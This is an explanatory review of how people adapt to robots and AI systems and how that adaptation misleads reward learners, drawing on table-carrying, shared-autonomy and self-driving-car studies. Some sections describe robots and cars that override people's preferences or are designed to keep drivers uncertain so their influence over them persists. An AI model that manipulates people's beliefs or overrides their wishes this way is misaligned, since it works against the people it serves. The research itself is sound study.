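# How people adapt to robots and AI assistants, and what this does to models of their values

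## Human models and why deployment can make them wrong

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system uses a person's behavior to infer what she wants, then acts on that inference. Engineers use it because it is hard to write down what a machine should aim for. A music service that picks the next song from past likes is a reward learner. So is a robot arm that changes how it moves after someone pushes it away, or a chatbot whose developers trained it on people's choices between pairs of answers. Researchers write what the person wants as a reward function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. A person's values are what she wants from outcomes, expressed in such a function, and they are distinct from her beliefs, skills, habits and tactics.

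A system has to infer a person's reward function from visible acts, such as a button press, a shove or a rating. To do this, it needs an observation model, a rule for how the person's hidden values produce those acts. An observation model is one kind of human model, meaning any rule, usually fitted to data, that predicts what a person will do in a given situation.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) showed that many observation models share one form. They represent a person's action as a choice from a set of options, and a "grounding function" translates each option into something the robot could do, so that the option can be given a reward. For example, a person who hits a robot's off switch could have left it alone. Leaving it alone stands for the path the robot was about to follow, and hitting it stands for the same path cut short, so the robot can infer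 that she prefers the shorter path. Sometimes the options are clear, as when a program shows someone two clips and asks which is better. At other times the designer has to guess them, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can distort the inference.

The standard assumption about how she chooses is that she is Boltzmann-rational, which means that she picks better options more often, though not always. If r(c) is the reward of option c, she picks it with probability

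P(c | r) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

The sum runs over every option c′ open to her. The rationality parameter β sets how closely her choices follow her values. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always taking the best option. The formula is older than reward learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that statisticians know it as the multinomial logit model or, when there are only two options, the Bradley–Terry model.

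A reward learner uses the formula to infer a person's reward function from their choices. It starts with a probability for each candidate reward function, multiplies it by the probability that the formula gives to the observed choice under that candidate, and rescales so that the total is 1. Candidates that made the choice likely gain weight. This inference depends on the formula being right about the person. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) points out that if Boltzmann rationality cannot explain what people do even when the reward is known, nobody can recover the correct reward from their behavior alone.

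### A listener who stops pressing "like"

Suppose a listener can press a like button or do nothing whenever a streaming app plays a certain song. Doing nothing has value 0, the song has value 1, and β is 1. By the formula, her chance of pressing is e / (e + 1), or about 73%. While this model of her is correct, the app can recover the song's value of 1 by taking the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.73 / 0.27).

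Then she notices that each like brings many similar songs. She enjoys the song as much as before but now presses the button only 40% of the time. The same inversion gives ln(0.40 / 0.60), about −0.41. The app now scores the song as one she dislikes, and may well stop playing it.

Her new press rate is adapted behavior, which is a change in what a person does that the system causes without changing the person's values. The fitted model has become less accurate because the behavior it describes has changed, which is called model drift. More data will not help, because as long as she presses 40% of the time, each further week of records narrows the learner's estimate around −0.41. Pooling equal amounts of old and new data gives about 0.26, which was never correct for her. Carelessness cannot explain the change either, because with a song worth 1, the press rate is at least one half for any β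 of zero or more.

In Jeon and colleagues' terms, the song's reward stayed the same, but the grounding changed, because a press used to stand for the song alone and now stands for the song plus a pile of imitations. A press rate of 40% fits a listener who dislikes the song as well as it fits one who values the song at 1 and the pile at −1.41, so press counts alone cannot distinguish the two.

The app went wrong because it relied on the stationarity assumption, which holds that the link from a person's values to her behavior stays fixed over time. For someone who demonstrates a task, Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, define it as the assumption that her policy, the rule by which she picks an action in each situation, does not change. They found the assumption in the vast majority of work on inferring rewards from behavior. The Boltzmann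 formula does not relax it, because nothing in the formula changes over time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that Boltzmann rationality is not itself a model of learning; β captures how imperfectly a person chooses.

Assuming that a person's behavior is stationary can cause large errors, at least in simulation. Giles and Chan simulated a demonstrator learning to navigate a small grid world and an observer trying to infer which of 25 reward functions the demonstrator had. After 181 demonstrations, an observer that assumed the demonstrator was stationary gave the true reward function a probability barely above the initial 4%. Its inferences were worst for the earliest demonstrations and improved as the demonstrator's behavior settled, which supports the common practice of letting people rehearse before recording them. Rehearsal works for skills that level off,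 but it doesn't help with the listener, who can only find out what a like does once the app is live. It also wouldn't have helped in the driving experiments of *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025), where an autonomous car with a static human model got drivers to yield at first, until they adapted to ignore or avoid it.

### What can change in a person

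Skill is the simplest case. Someone flying a camera drone for the first time zigzags across the field, and a month later she flies straight. A learning algorithm that mistook the zigzags for a preference would reproduce them. Skill can also decline. Kress-Gazit, Eder and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction*, mention that people tire between morning and evening, and that their functional ability can improve or deteriorate over months.

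Beliefs about the system can change too. Many people think a room warms up faster if they turn the thermostat higher, so they set it to 26 degrees when they want 20. Once they learn how a thermostat works, they set it to 20, although the temperature they want hasn't changed. Chatbot users also form theories about how the system works. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), some users blamed a chatbot's flattery on its training to please human raters, and others blamed the habits of its users. One stopped using AI in emotional contexts.

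Trust, the belief that a system will do its job, is worth treating separately from other beliefs because it changes so readily with experience. A driver with a new navigation app checks the first few routes against a map and then stops checking. Kress-Gazit and colleagues describe machine operators who cut corners and pass closer to obstacles as the machine becomes familiar, and users who give less control input as they come to trust a system's autonomy. Their article is about open problems and offers these examples as illustrations, without figures.

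Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss relationship questions with a chatbot on five consecutive days. From session to session, people rated the chatbot as more competent and more useful, felt closer to it, disclosed more to it and said they were more willing to take its advice. This also happened in the group whose chatbot kept no memory between days, so the chatbot's memory cannot explain it. The increases were small, roughly 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations per session. Repeated contact may not account for the whole rise, because every group used a chatbot and the analysis excluded the roughly one in ten participants who dropped out. Still, a model of these users fitted on the first day would have been somewhat inaccurate by the fifth.

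A habit can persist after the reason for it is gone. A commuter always taps the top route in her travel app because for a year it was the fastest. When the app starts to list routes by price, she still taps the top one. To an observer, habit and trust can look the same. Moghaddam and Alipour (2026), in *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, imagine a factory worker who no longer glances up when a robot approaches. He may have grown used to the robot or become complacent, and an observer can tell which only when the robot does something unusual.

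People also behave strategically, acting now to change what a system will do later. A father plays nursery songs in the car on his own account and enjoys some of them, but he never presses the like button because he does not want them in his playlist on Monday. Experimenters have looked for this behavior in music listeners. The listener in the worked example changed both her beliefs and her strategy. She learned something about the app and then held back her likes to steer it.

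Finally, values themselves can change. Someone who never cared for jazz hears it in a café every morning for a year and comes to love it. This is close to an example Giles and Chan give of non-stationary behavior, in which a person does not know how much she enjoys a genre until she has tried it. Her play counts may be the same whether listening revealed a taste she already had, which changes her beliefs, or created the taste, which changes her values.

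Some papers draw the line between beliefs and values differently. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) models a person whose "reward matrix" changes as she works with a robot, and *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) also drops the assumption that her reward function is static. In the game-theoretic model, the person learns which actions lead to high reward, either from the robot's actions or from her own experience. Her estimate of the reward changes, but her aim may stay the same. Whether this is called a change in belief or in reward hardly matters for predicting her next move. It does matter for reward learning, because a system that records a new belief as a new value will treat an effect of its own behavior as something she wanted.

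### The Lucas critique

Economists ran into the same difficulty half a century ago. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas argued that a relation estimated under one policy may fail under another, because it depends on people's decision rules, which they revise when the policy changes. His main target was the apparent trade-off between inflation and unemployment. In past data, higher inflation had gone along with lower unemployment, and the large forecasting models implied that a government could keep employment higher by keeping inflation higher. But firms and workers set prices and wages based on what they expect. Once higher inflation is the policy, they come to expect it, and the relation no longer holds. Lucas added that good short-term forecasts don't show that a model can evaluate a new policy. Forecasters in his day kept their models accurate by adjusting them after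 each run of errors, and he suspected that the drift they were correcting came partly from people adapting.

A streaming app that refits its model every night has the same problem. It will correctly predict that the listener presses "like" 40% of the time but still misestimate how much the listener values the song. Engineers who check a reward learner only by how well it predicts the next click would not notice the error.

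Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, built a database of all the articles in the Social Science Citation Index that cite Lucas's paper and found virtually no evidence in them that substantiates the critique. They also presented British money demand as a case that refutes it. Lucas's argument establishes that a fitted relation can fail when policy changes, but this doesn't show that it has failed in any particular case. An untested guess is that the problem may be worse for reward learners than for models of money demand, because a listener whose queue fills up right after she presses a button is more likely to notice the rule than a household is to notice a shift in monetary policy.

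### How rarely researchers study mutual adaptation

Measurements of adaptation are scarce, especially for co-adaptation, in which person and system each change in response to the other. Moghaddam and Alipour reviewed 50 works on adaptive collaboration between people and AI. In 23 of them, the design was single-shot and neither side adapted. Of the other 27, the reviewers coded 8 as the AI adapting to the person, 12 as the person adapting to the AI, and 7 as each adapting to the other. Only 11 of the 50 followed people beyond a single episode, which is too short to show drift that takes days. The reviewers chose works to cover the range of mechanisms, not to sample the whole field, so 7 in 50 is only a rough indication of how often studies find co-adaptation.

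In an earlier review, *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation*, Kumar, Chen and Wang (2024) searched for papers on two-way adaptation, so the high share they classed that way, 69 of 82, doesn't show that such work is common. They date the first study of the subject to 2002 and count about one paper a year from then until 2017, with most of the growth after 2020. Their totals vary between 77 and 82 papers within the review. Most experiments took place in laboratories. The average study had about 20 participants up to 2019 and about 32 from 2020 on, and 23 of 77 papers gave no participant numbers. The reviewers judged that only 8 had a sample of significant size.

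## Carrying a table with a robot that models human adaptation

A person and a robot have to carry a table out of a room. They can turn it clockwise, so that the robot ends up facing the door, or counterclockwise, so that the robot ends up facing away from it. Clockwise works better because the robot's forward-facing sensor has a clear view of the door only when the robot faces it. A newcomer doesn't know about the sensor and may well prefer the other direction. If the two push in opposite directions, the table doesn't move.

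In *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017) designed a robot controller for this situation. If the robot always follows its partner, they will leave the room the worse way whenever she prefers it. Always insisting on the better way gets the better result but may lose her trust, and people who distrust a robot may stop using it. The controller therefore estimates during the task how likely the partner is to change direction, and the robot insists only while that seems likely enough.

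### Estimating how willing someone is to adapt

The controller models the person using the Bounded-Memory Adaptation Model. This model starts from a short list of strategies, or modes, each of which is a plan for both partners. Here the two modes are "both turn clockwise" and "both turn counterclockwise", so a single push shows which mode someone is following.

The model assumes that the person remembers only the last k steps and takes the robot's mode to be the one it followed most often in them. If that mode differs from her own, she switches to it on the next step with probability α and otherwise keeps her own. Nikolaidis and his co-authors call α her adaptability, which ranges from 0 for someone who never switches to 1 for someone who always switches on the next step. The model treats α as fixed for the whole task, and the robot doesn't know it in advance.

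The robot considers five possible values of α and starts by giving each a probability of 0.2. Suppose it pushes clockwise and the person pushes counterclockwise. This first clash reveals nothing about α, because she had not yet seen what the robot would do. After each later push, the robot updates the five probabilities in the same way as a reward learner, with 1 − α as the chance of her insisting and α as the chance of her switching. Leaving aside a small probability that the model reserves for random actions, the results are:

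| | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 | Average α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| She insists once | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.25 |
| She insists twice | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.17 |
| She insists once, then switches | 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.50 |

To turn this estimate into a decision, the researchers used a mixed-observability Markov decision process, a planning problem in which the robot can see the table's angle and the recent moves but has to estimate α. A solver then looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. The robot gives in to stubborn people without an explicit rule to do so, because the table doesn't move during a clash and insisting against someone with α = 0 therefore never earns any reward.

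A simplified version shows where the turning point comes from. Let one agreed push finish the job, with a reward of 20 for the better way out and 15 for the worse, and let each step of delay multiply the reward by 0.9. Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues (2017), in *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration*, used these values when they simulated the same table. If the robot complies, assume that it gets 15 right away. If it insists once more and complies after that, it can expect

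p · 20 + (1 − p) · 0.9 · 15

where p is the average α from the table. After one refusal p is 0.25 and the sum is about 15.1, so insisting is slightly better. After two refusals p is 0.17, the sum drops to 14.6, and the robot should comply.

The robot's assumption about the length of a person's memory, k, can determine whether it treats the same push as giving way or holding out. A pilot study with 30 people used k = 1, and in 23% of the runs the person and robot kept swapping directions. The robot would yield just as the person switched, and she would then go back to her original direction. Because the robot had been pushing that way one step earlier, the one-step model treated her return as adaptation to the robot. The robot therefore raised its estimate of α and pushed against her. With k = 3, the same move lowered the estimate.

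### How many people switched

The main experiment took place online, with 69 people from Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace. They clicked a button to choose which way to turn the table. If HERB, the robot, had chosen the same direction, they watched a video of the table turning. Otherwise, they saw a message that they had tried to turn it differently from the robot. Before the task, each person said how they preferred to carry the table. The experimenters nudged people toward the worse way by starting with the table slightly turned in that direction, and they excluded anyone who still chose the robot's way.

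One group worked with the adaptive robot. In a second group, person and robot swapped roles for a round so that the robot could learn what the person preferred, a method called cross-training. In the third group, the robot always pushed clockwise. With the adaptive robot, 57% of people carried the table the robot's way in the final trial, compared with 26% after cross-training. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.036), though it rests on only 46 people. Everyone in the third group switched, because there was no other way to finish. The study measured team performance only by which way the table went out. The researchers had declared one way better, and the task involved no real robot or door.

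People agreed more strongly that HERB was trustworthy when it adapted than when it always insisted, but the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and their satisfaction did not differ detectably. Trust in the adapting robot was no worse than after cross-training, within a margin of half a point on a five-point scale. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026) found the same tension between influencing people and keeping their trust in a driving study. The median trust rating was 5 for a car that yielded, 3 for one that adapted and 2 for one that only tried to influence the driver.

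More people switch when the robot can tell them what to do. Nikolaidis and colleagues repeated the table task with 151 people and three versions of the adaptive robot. When the robot stayed silent, 60% switched. When it could say "I think I know the best way of doing the task", 79% switched, which was not significantly more. When it could give a command such as "Let's rotate the table clockwise", everyone switched. The researchers had expected commands to work differently from pushing, so they gave the model a second parameter, compliance, for the probability that a person follows an instruction.

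The command did not measurably reduce people's trust in the robot. The claim to know best was less successful because many people didn't believe it. One participant wrote that "maybe he knew a better way or maybe he was programmed to oppose me". When the robot dropped "I think" from the sentence, 90% of people switched, but this increase was again not significant, and people still doubted the robot.

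### Is adaptability a trait?

Two further experiments in the 2017 table study tested whether α is stable from one task to the next, as it should be if it belongs to the person. In the first, 43 people carried the table in two rounds of two trials each, and the robot's estimate of α was reset between rounds. Everyone who had switched to the robot's way in the first round used it again in the second. Of those who had not switched, only 13% did so in the second round, although they now trusted the robot more than at the start. They had also become more confident in their own ability to do the task, which the researchers think is why they stuck to what had worked. In the first round, people who trusted the robot more and themselves less were more likely to switch.

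The second experiment added a new task. After the table task, 58 people met the robot in a hallway, where both started toward the same side and one had to move over. Of those who had held out over the table, 79% held out again, while only half of those who had given way did so in the hallway. Behavior in the first task weakly predicted behavior in the second, accounting for about 12% of the variation.

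People's written comments afterwards suggest that much of this came from what they expected of the robot rather than from their own dispositions. "I knew that the robot would change if I stood my ground," one explained. People who had held out over the table had seen the robot give in, and many expected it to do so again. Others relied on the social rule of walking on the right and expected the robot to move eventually.

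A robot that complies with stubborn people also teaches them that stubbornness works. The model leaves out this kind of co-adaptation because it updates the robot's estimate of α but treats α itself as constant. When someone insists in the hallway, the robot infers that she is unwilling to adapt and doesn't account for its own part in making her unwilling. The researchers suggest that people adapt less the more they expect the robot to adapt, but they left that for later work. A person who switches once may also stop yielding later. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* found this with drivers who learned to ignore a robot car.

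### Asking people why they switched

In the table task, the robot can't make progress without the person, but many assistive robots can. In shared autonomy, a person steers a robot with a joystick while the robot's software helps, and the software can in principle ignore the person's input altogether. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) extended the model to this setting. Participants used a joystick to direct a robot arm toward one of two bottles, and the researchers set up the task so that the bottle each person didn't choose was the better one for the robot to take first.

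They had to change the model in two ways. Moving the arm straight ahead could lead to either bottle, so a single movement no longer reveals a mode. The robot therefore estimates the person's goal and her α together. Since disagreement doesn't stop the arm, they also added a penalty, C, for every step on which the robot seems to be heading for a different bottle from the person's. The better bottle was worth 11, the other 10, and C was −0.32. Ignoring discounting, just over three steps of disagreement cancel the better bottle's one-point advantage, so it is worthwhile for the robot to give in to someone who won't adapt.

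The 51 participants each did the task three times. Of the 16 who worked with the adaptive arm, 9 steered toward the robot's bottle in the last trial, and 12 did so at least once. When the arm helped people reach the bottle they wanted, only 2 of 17 ever switched bottles. Average rewards were significantly higher with the adaptive arm than with the helpful one. A third arm, which ignored people's input and always went to the better bottle, necessarily earned the highest rewards. People trusted the adaptive arm (3.94 out of 5) about as much as the helpful one and significantly more than the one that ignored them. Some of this gap may come from the instructions, because only the adaptive and helpful groups had been told that "the robot has a mind of its own".

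The researchers also interviewed the people who had changed their strategy and asked them why. All but one gave reasons related to what the robot did. Together with the low rate of switching in the helpful-arm group, this is good evidence that the robot caused the change. It doesn't show what kind of change it was, since a person who thinks "the robot must know something" and one who thinks "it's easier to go along" would both mention the robot. The published results don't break the answers down further, but they do show that at least three people went to the robot's bottle in an earlier trial and returned to their own in the last one, which does not look like a lasting new preference.

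How often the robot gives in also depends on the penalty C, which its designers choose. In his doctoral thesis, *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis varied C in simulation. When C was below 0.32, the robot went to the better bottle whatever the person wanted. At 0.45 or more, it followed the person almost every time. He suggested letting the penalty vary during the task, or modeling trust directly instead of using disagreement as a stand-in for it.

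### When people learn what the robot cannot do

The Bounded-Memory Adaptation Model assumes that a person who disagrees with the robot either adopts its plan or keeps her own. People often do something in between. For example, a person who sees the robot knock something over might move that object out of its way next time, without adopting the robot's whole plan. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* offers an alternative model for such cases, in which the person always chooses what she thinks is the best response to the robot's action, based on beliefs about the robot that may be wrong at first.

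The test was a table-clearing task. The person puts two cups in a blue bin while the robot fetches bottles, and the reward is the number of objects in the bins at the end. The robot has two weaknesses that she doesn't know about. If it reaches for the nearer bottle, it knocks the blue bin off the table unless she has moved it. And it can't lift the farther bottle unless she has emptied out the water. This gives the following rewards:

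| Robot's action | She clears the cups | She also moves the bin | She also empties the bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Fetches the nearer bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Fetches both bottles | 0 | 0 | 4 |

At first she only clears the cups, because she has no reason to do more. After each round, with probability α, she learns the true rewards in the row the robot just played, but nothing about the other rows. This α is different from the one in the table-carrying task, which stood for her willingness to go along.

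Under this model, the robot can sometimes score higher by failing on purpose at first. Suppose there are three rounds and α is 0.9, the value the researchers used. If the robot tries for both bottles every time, the first round yields 0, but the next two yield about 3.6 and 4.0 on average, or 7.6 in total. Going for the nearer bottle every time yields about 6.8. Suppose instead that the robot predicts she will learn every row at once from any outcome. It will start with the nearer bottle, to get 1 point instead of 0, and then go for both, expecting her to have emptied the bottle. If she in fact learns only what she has seen, that plan yields 1, then 0, then 3.6, for a total of 4.6.

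Sixty people recruited on a university campus behaved much more like row-by-row learners. The robot that assumed row-by-row learning earned 42% more than the one that assumed complete learning. Six of the ten people whose robot had started with the nearer bottle did not work out that it would fail to lift the other one. In a second version, the experimenter asked participants after each round what they would do next and entered the answer into the robot's program, and the advantage was 52%. The comparison is limited because the losing robot used a variant of the best-response model in which people learn everything at once, and nobody ran the Bounded-Memory Adaptation Model on this task.

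The better model also overestimated how quickly people would learn. It predicted that 90% would know to empty the bottle by the second round, but only 73% did, and everyone did by the third. The participants were students and others on a campus who had just heard an explanation of torque, so the rate could be quite different elsewhere. Three of the eleven people whose robot began by trying for both bottles emptied the water in the first round, before the robot had failed. They said there was enough time to do it, but to an observer they would have looked as if they already understood the robot's limits.

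### What a switch reveals

A reward learner could misread someone in the table experiment whose robot always insisted on its own way. She might say that she wants the robot to face away from the door, push that way twice, then give in and turn the table clockwise. If the learner treats every push as a choice between the two ways out, it will count her last few pushes as evidence that she prefers the robot's way. But the table wouldn't have moved if she had kept pushing her own way. Her actual choice was between getting the table out the robot's way and not getting it out at all, so her switch shows only that she wanted to finish. This is the same grounding problem as with the listener's like button. All the participants in that group switched, so a learner that made this mistake would have made it about every one of them.

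With an adaptive robot, it is less clear why a person switches, because she might get her way if she kept pushing. She may switch because she does what she is told. The jump from 60% to 100% when the robot could give commands suggests that many people will, since a command to turn clockwise contains no reason for doing so. She may also switch because she has learned something, or thinks she has. Some participants correctly guessed that HERB "wanted to see the doorway", although nobody had told them about the sensor. Or she may have come to like the robot's way better for its own sake. I expect this to be rare in a task lasting a few minutes, in which people had no stake in the outcome and had picked their original direction after a nudge, but none of these experiments measured it.

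The Bounded-Memory Adaptation Model treats these cases alike, raising α by the same amount in each, which is fine for predicting the next push. The robot's goal also leaves out the person's own preference, except for the penalty for disagreement in the joystick version. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, a summary paper with the same title as the thesis, argues that a robot with information the person lacks should maximize its own reward function and not hers. This makes sense if she lacks only a fact about a sensor. But suppose she has a bad knee, and turning the table clockwise means she has to walk backwards. If she pushes back once and then gives way, the robot's estimate of her α returns to 0.5 and the run counts as a success.

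The best-response model assumes that when a person changes their behavior, they have learned something about the robot. This is a safe assumption in the table-clearing task, because the experimenters had told everyone to get as many objects as possible into the bins. People's goal was known, so only their beliefs could be wrong. When a robot works in someone's kitchen, that person's goal may not be known. If she starts moving the bin, she may have learned that the robot knocks it over, or she may just want it somewhere else.

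Letting people choose freely after they switched would help distinguish some of these cases. In the repeated table trials, everyone who had switched went the robot's way again in the second round, but the robot opened that round by pushing clockwise, so they were under the same pressure as before. If the robot had waited for them to move first, people who had only wanted to avoid a standoff could have gone back to their own direction. Those who had guessed at the robot's reason would probably have kept to the new direction, but so would anyone who had come to prefer it, so even this test could not fully separate a new belief from a new value.

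## Drivers who meet the same self-driving car again and again

Unlike a robot helping someone carry a table, a self-driving car mostly has separate goals from the driver in the next lane, and each is in the other's way. Engineers traditionally had the car predict where nearby drivers would go and then keep clear of them, which tends to make it drive defensively. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) also accounted for how those drivers react to the car. If the car moves into a lane, the driver behind will probably brake, and a car that can predict the braking can plan to cause it.

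### Planning around a predicted reaction

*Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017) describes the full method, which begins with a model of the driver. In this model, the driver's reward is a weighted sum of features such as speed, position in the lane and distance from other cars. Sadigh fitted the weights to one person's demonstrations in a driving simulator, using a version of the Boltzmann formula.

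The car then plans in two layers. Let x be the current positions and speeds of both cars, u_R the steering and acceleration that the robot car plans for the next few moments, and u_H the same for the driver. For any plan u_R, the model predicts that the driver will respond with

u_H*(x, u_R) = the u_H that maximizes R_H(x, u_R, u_H)

where R_H is her total reward. The car chooses

u_R* = the u_R that maximizes R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(x, u_R))

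where R_R is its own. The plan affects R_R both directly and through the driver's reaction, and the second route is what allows the car to influence her. After carrying out the first step of the plan, the car plans again.

In a made-up example, the driver chooses a speed v, in meters per second, and the car chooses m, how far it moves into her lane, from 0 to 1. Suppose her reward is −½(v − 30)² − 10mv, which means she likes to drive at 30 but dislikes driving fast near a car that is cutting in. Her best response is v = 30 − 10m. If the car's goal is to slow her down, it will move fully into her lane and predict that she will slow to 20.

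This arrangement is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower chooses the best response. The model assumes that the driver correctly predicts what the car will do over the next few moments and treats those actions as fixed. Sadigh defended this as good enough for everyday driving, but warned that the model "would certainly not work well in adversarial scenarios".

She tested the planner on ten licensed drivers in a simulator. Sometimes the car was rewarded only for making progress without crashing, and sometimes also for having an effect on the driver. With the added reward, it merged in front of people to slow them down, straddled two lanes to make them change lanes, and backed up slightly to let them cross an intersection first. All three maneuvers worked significantly better than the ordinary driving, and the planner found them without anyone programming them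 in. But people reacted less strongly than the model predicted, and the analysis compared only the two kinds of car, without checking whether reactions changed between early and late encounters.

### Thirty-six encounters

*Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Mun and colleagues, 2022) tested whether such influence lasts. Each participant met a simulated self-driving car 36 times, 12 times each on a highway, at an intersection and in a roundabout. The car planned as a Stackelberg leader. It was designed to slow people down, so its reward was minus the speed of the person's car, with a penalty of 10 for a collision. It planned as if people wanted what their on-screen score rewarded, which was making progress, staying on the road and avoiding collisions, with a penalty of 100 for a crash. Relative to speed, the crash penalty it assumed for the driver was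 therefore ten times the penalty in its own reward.

Forty-five people took part online, where they watched an animation of the start of each encounter and chose from a menu whether to yield or pass. Another ten drove in person with a steering wheel and pedals. They first practiced without the autonomous car until they reached expert-level scores, so better steering is unlikely to explain any later change in how they drove.

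Online, people passed the car significantly more often in the last encounter than in the first (Z = −5.798, p < 0.001). The percentages appear only in a graph, but the test statistics reveal the counts. If a people change from yielding to passing and b change the other way, the size of this statistic is (a − b)/√(a + b). On the highway it was 4.583, which is √21. With 45 people, this is possible only if 21 switched to passing and nobody switched to yielding. The same arithmetic gives counts for the other two settings:

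| Setting | Yielded first, passed last | Passed first, yielded last | Rise in passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 21 | 0 | 47 points |
| Intersection | 20 | 2 | 40 points |
| Roundabout | 8 | 4 | 9 points |
| All three | 49 | 6 | 32 points |

The totals give 43/√55, or 5.798, which matches the published overall figure. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, the 2025 extension, reprints this experiment and reports the separate statistics for the highway and intersection. The change in the roundabout was not significant. People there rarely yielded even at first, perhaps because they thought they had the right of way.

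In all three settings, the in-person drivers got significantly farther in their last encounter than in their first. Across the three settings combined, the average gain was about 1.1 times the standard deviation of the individual gains (t(29) = −5.952, p < 0.001). This test counts each of the ten drivers three times, so it somewhat overstates how certain the result is.

Neither group was compared with drivers who met a car that wasn't designed to slow them down, so some of the change may come from people growing bolder in a simulator, where a crash only loses them points. Still, a rise of 47 points on the highway, with no driver changing in the opposite direction, is hard to attribute to chance.

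### Why the reaction disappears

The car's model predicts that a driver who sees it merge will slow down, however many times she has seen it before. Sagheb and colleagues concluded that the online participants learned to ignore the maneuver, while the in-person drivers learned to anticipate and avoid it, for example by changing lanes and passing on the other side. A driver who knows that the car is about to merge can also accelerate to close the gap before it moves, so that she acts as the leader and the car has to respond to her.

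The driver can change her behavior in these ways while wanting the same things. The score rewarded the same things in the last encounter as in the first, so if people were playing for points, their new driving was adapted behavior. A reward learner could easily miss this. In the made-up example, suppose the driver has learned to get past before the car can move over, and keeps driving at 30. A learner that still uses v = 30 − km, where k is how much she minds a car cutting in, would record a full merge and a speed of 30. It would wrongly infer that k is 0, meaning she no longer minds.

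Updating the model during the drive doesn't necessarily solve this. In a later chapter of her thesis, Sadigh let the car estimate a driver's type by nudging toward the driver and observing the response. The "distracted" type had a lower weight on avoiding collisions than the "attentive" type. In a test with eight people, where some drives involved playing a phone game, the method helped the car tell the two types apart. But it assumes that a driver's type stays fixed whatever the car does. An attentive driver who has learned to hold her speed when the car nudges in would look much like a distracted one, and the car's estimate would shift toward the lower weight.

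The Virginia Tech experiment was also close to the adversarial case that the thesis warned about. The car earned more when the driver went slower, but the driver earned more by going faster, and their only shared incentive was to avoid a crash. People therefore had good reason to resist the car's influence. Influence may last longer when it benefits both sides. For example, a driver gains nothing by learning to resist a car that backs up at an intersection to let her go first.

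### Keeping the influence from fading

The 2022 study proposed making the car harder to predict. The simplest version adds random variation to its steering and acceleration, within limits meant to prevent collisions. Another rewards the car for varying its path from one encounter to the next. A third works on the driver's beliefs about the car. It assumes that she is unsure how much the car cares about coordinating with her, for example whether it really wants to avoid a collision, and that she updates her belief after each encounter. The car then maximizes

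total reward + λ · H(b′)

where b′ is the belief she will hold at the next encounter, H is its entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when every possibility seems equally likely, and λ sets how much the car values keeping her unsure.

Sagheb and colleagues compared these cars in simulation against five kinds of artificial driver. One imitated how the in-person participants drove in their first four highway encounters, and another imitated how they drove in their last four. The belief-based car slowed all five more than the original car did. One of the five was a pure Stackelberg player that never learns from experience, so the belief-based car's advantage cannot come only from countering adaptation.

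They then tested the belief-based method on 11 people who walked back and forth across a room to build a tower of blocks while a drone kept flying across their path. The original drone always backed off when a person came within a fixed distance. The belief-based drone switched at random between a shorter distance and a longer one. Over 25 crossings with each drone, the belief-based one spent significantly less time backing up. The original drone spent more time backing up in the last eight crossings than in the first eight, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.09), so its influence did not clearly fade. The study also had no drone that always used the shorter distance, so it can't separate the effect of being unpredictable from that of sometimes letting people come closer before backing off.

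The 2025 extension models the driver's adaptation directly. It describes her with two hidden quantities. The first, z, is her current strategy, such as driving defensively. The second, φ, is the rule by which she changes strategy in response to the car. With s for the state of the road and a_R and a_H for the two cars' actions, the model is

a_H = π(s, z)

next z = g_s(s, a_R, a_H, z, φ)

next φ = g_l(s, a_R, a_H, φ)

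Here π turns her strategy into an action, g_s describes her short-term reactions, and g_l describes her long-term adaptation. Earlier methods for influencing people leave out the last line or keep φ constant, much as the Bounded-Memory Adaptation Model keeps a person's adaptability constant. The car can't observe z or φ, so it estimates both from her driving and plans for the whole series of encounters. It may decide not to merge this time if merging again would teach her to drive more aggressively. The exact problem is usually too hard to solve, so the car uses an approximate solver.

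In one simulation, the artificial driver became the leader once the car had merged in front of it in more than three of the last six encounters, and became a follower again after a crash. Over 100 encounters, the new car held this driver back more than the Stackelberg car did and had fewer collisions. But the new car had an advantage because its φ represented exactly this choice between leading and following, and real drivers may change in ways that the designers have not listed.

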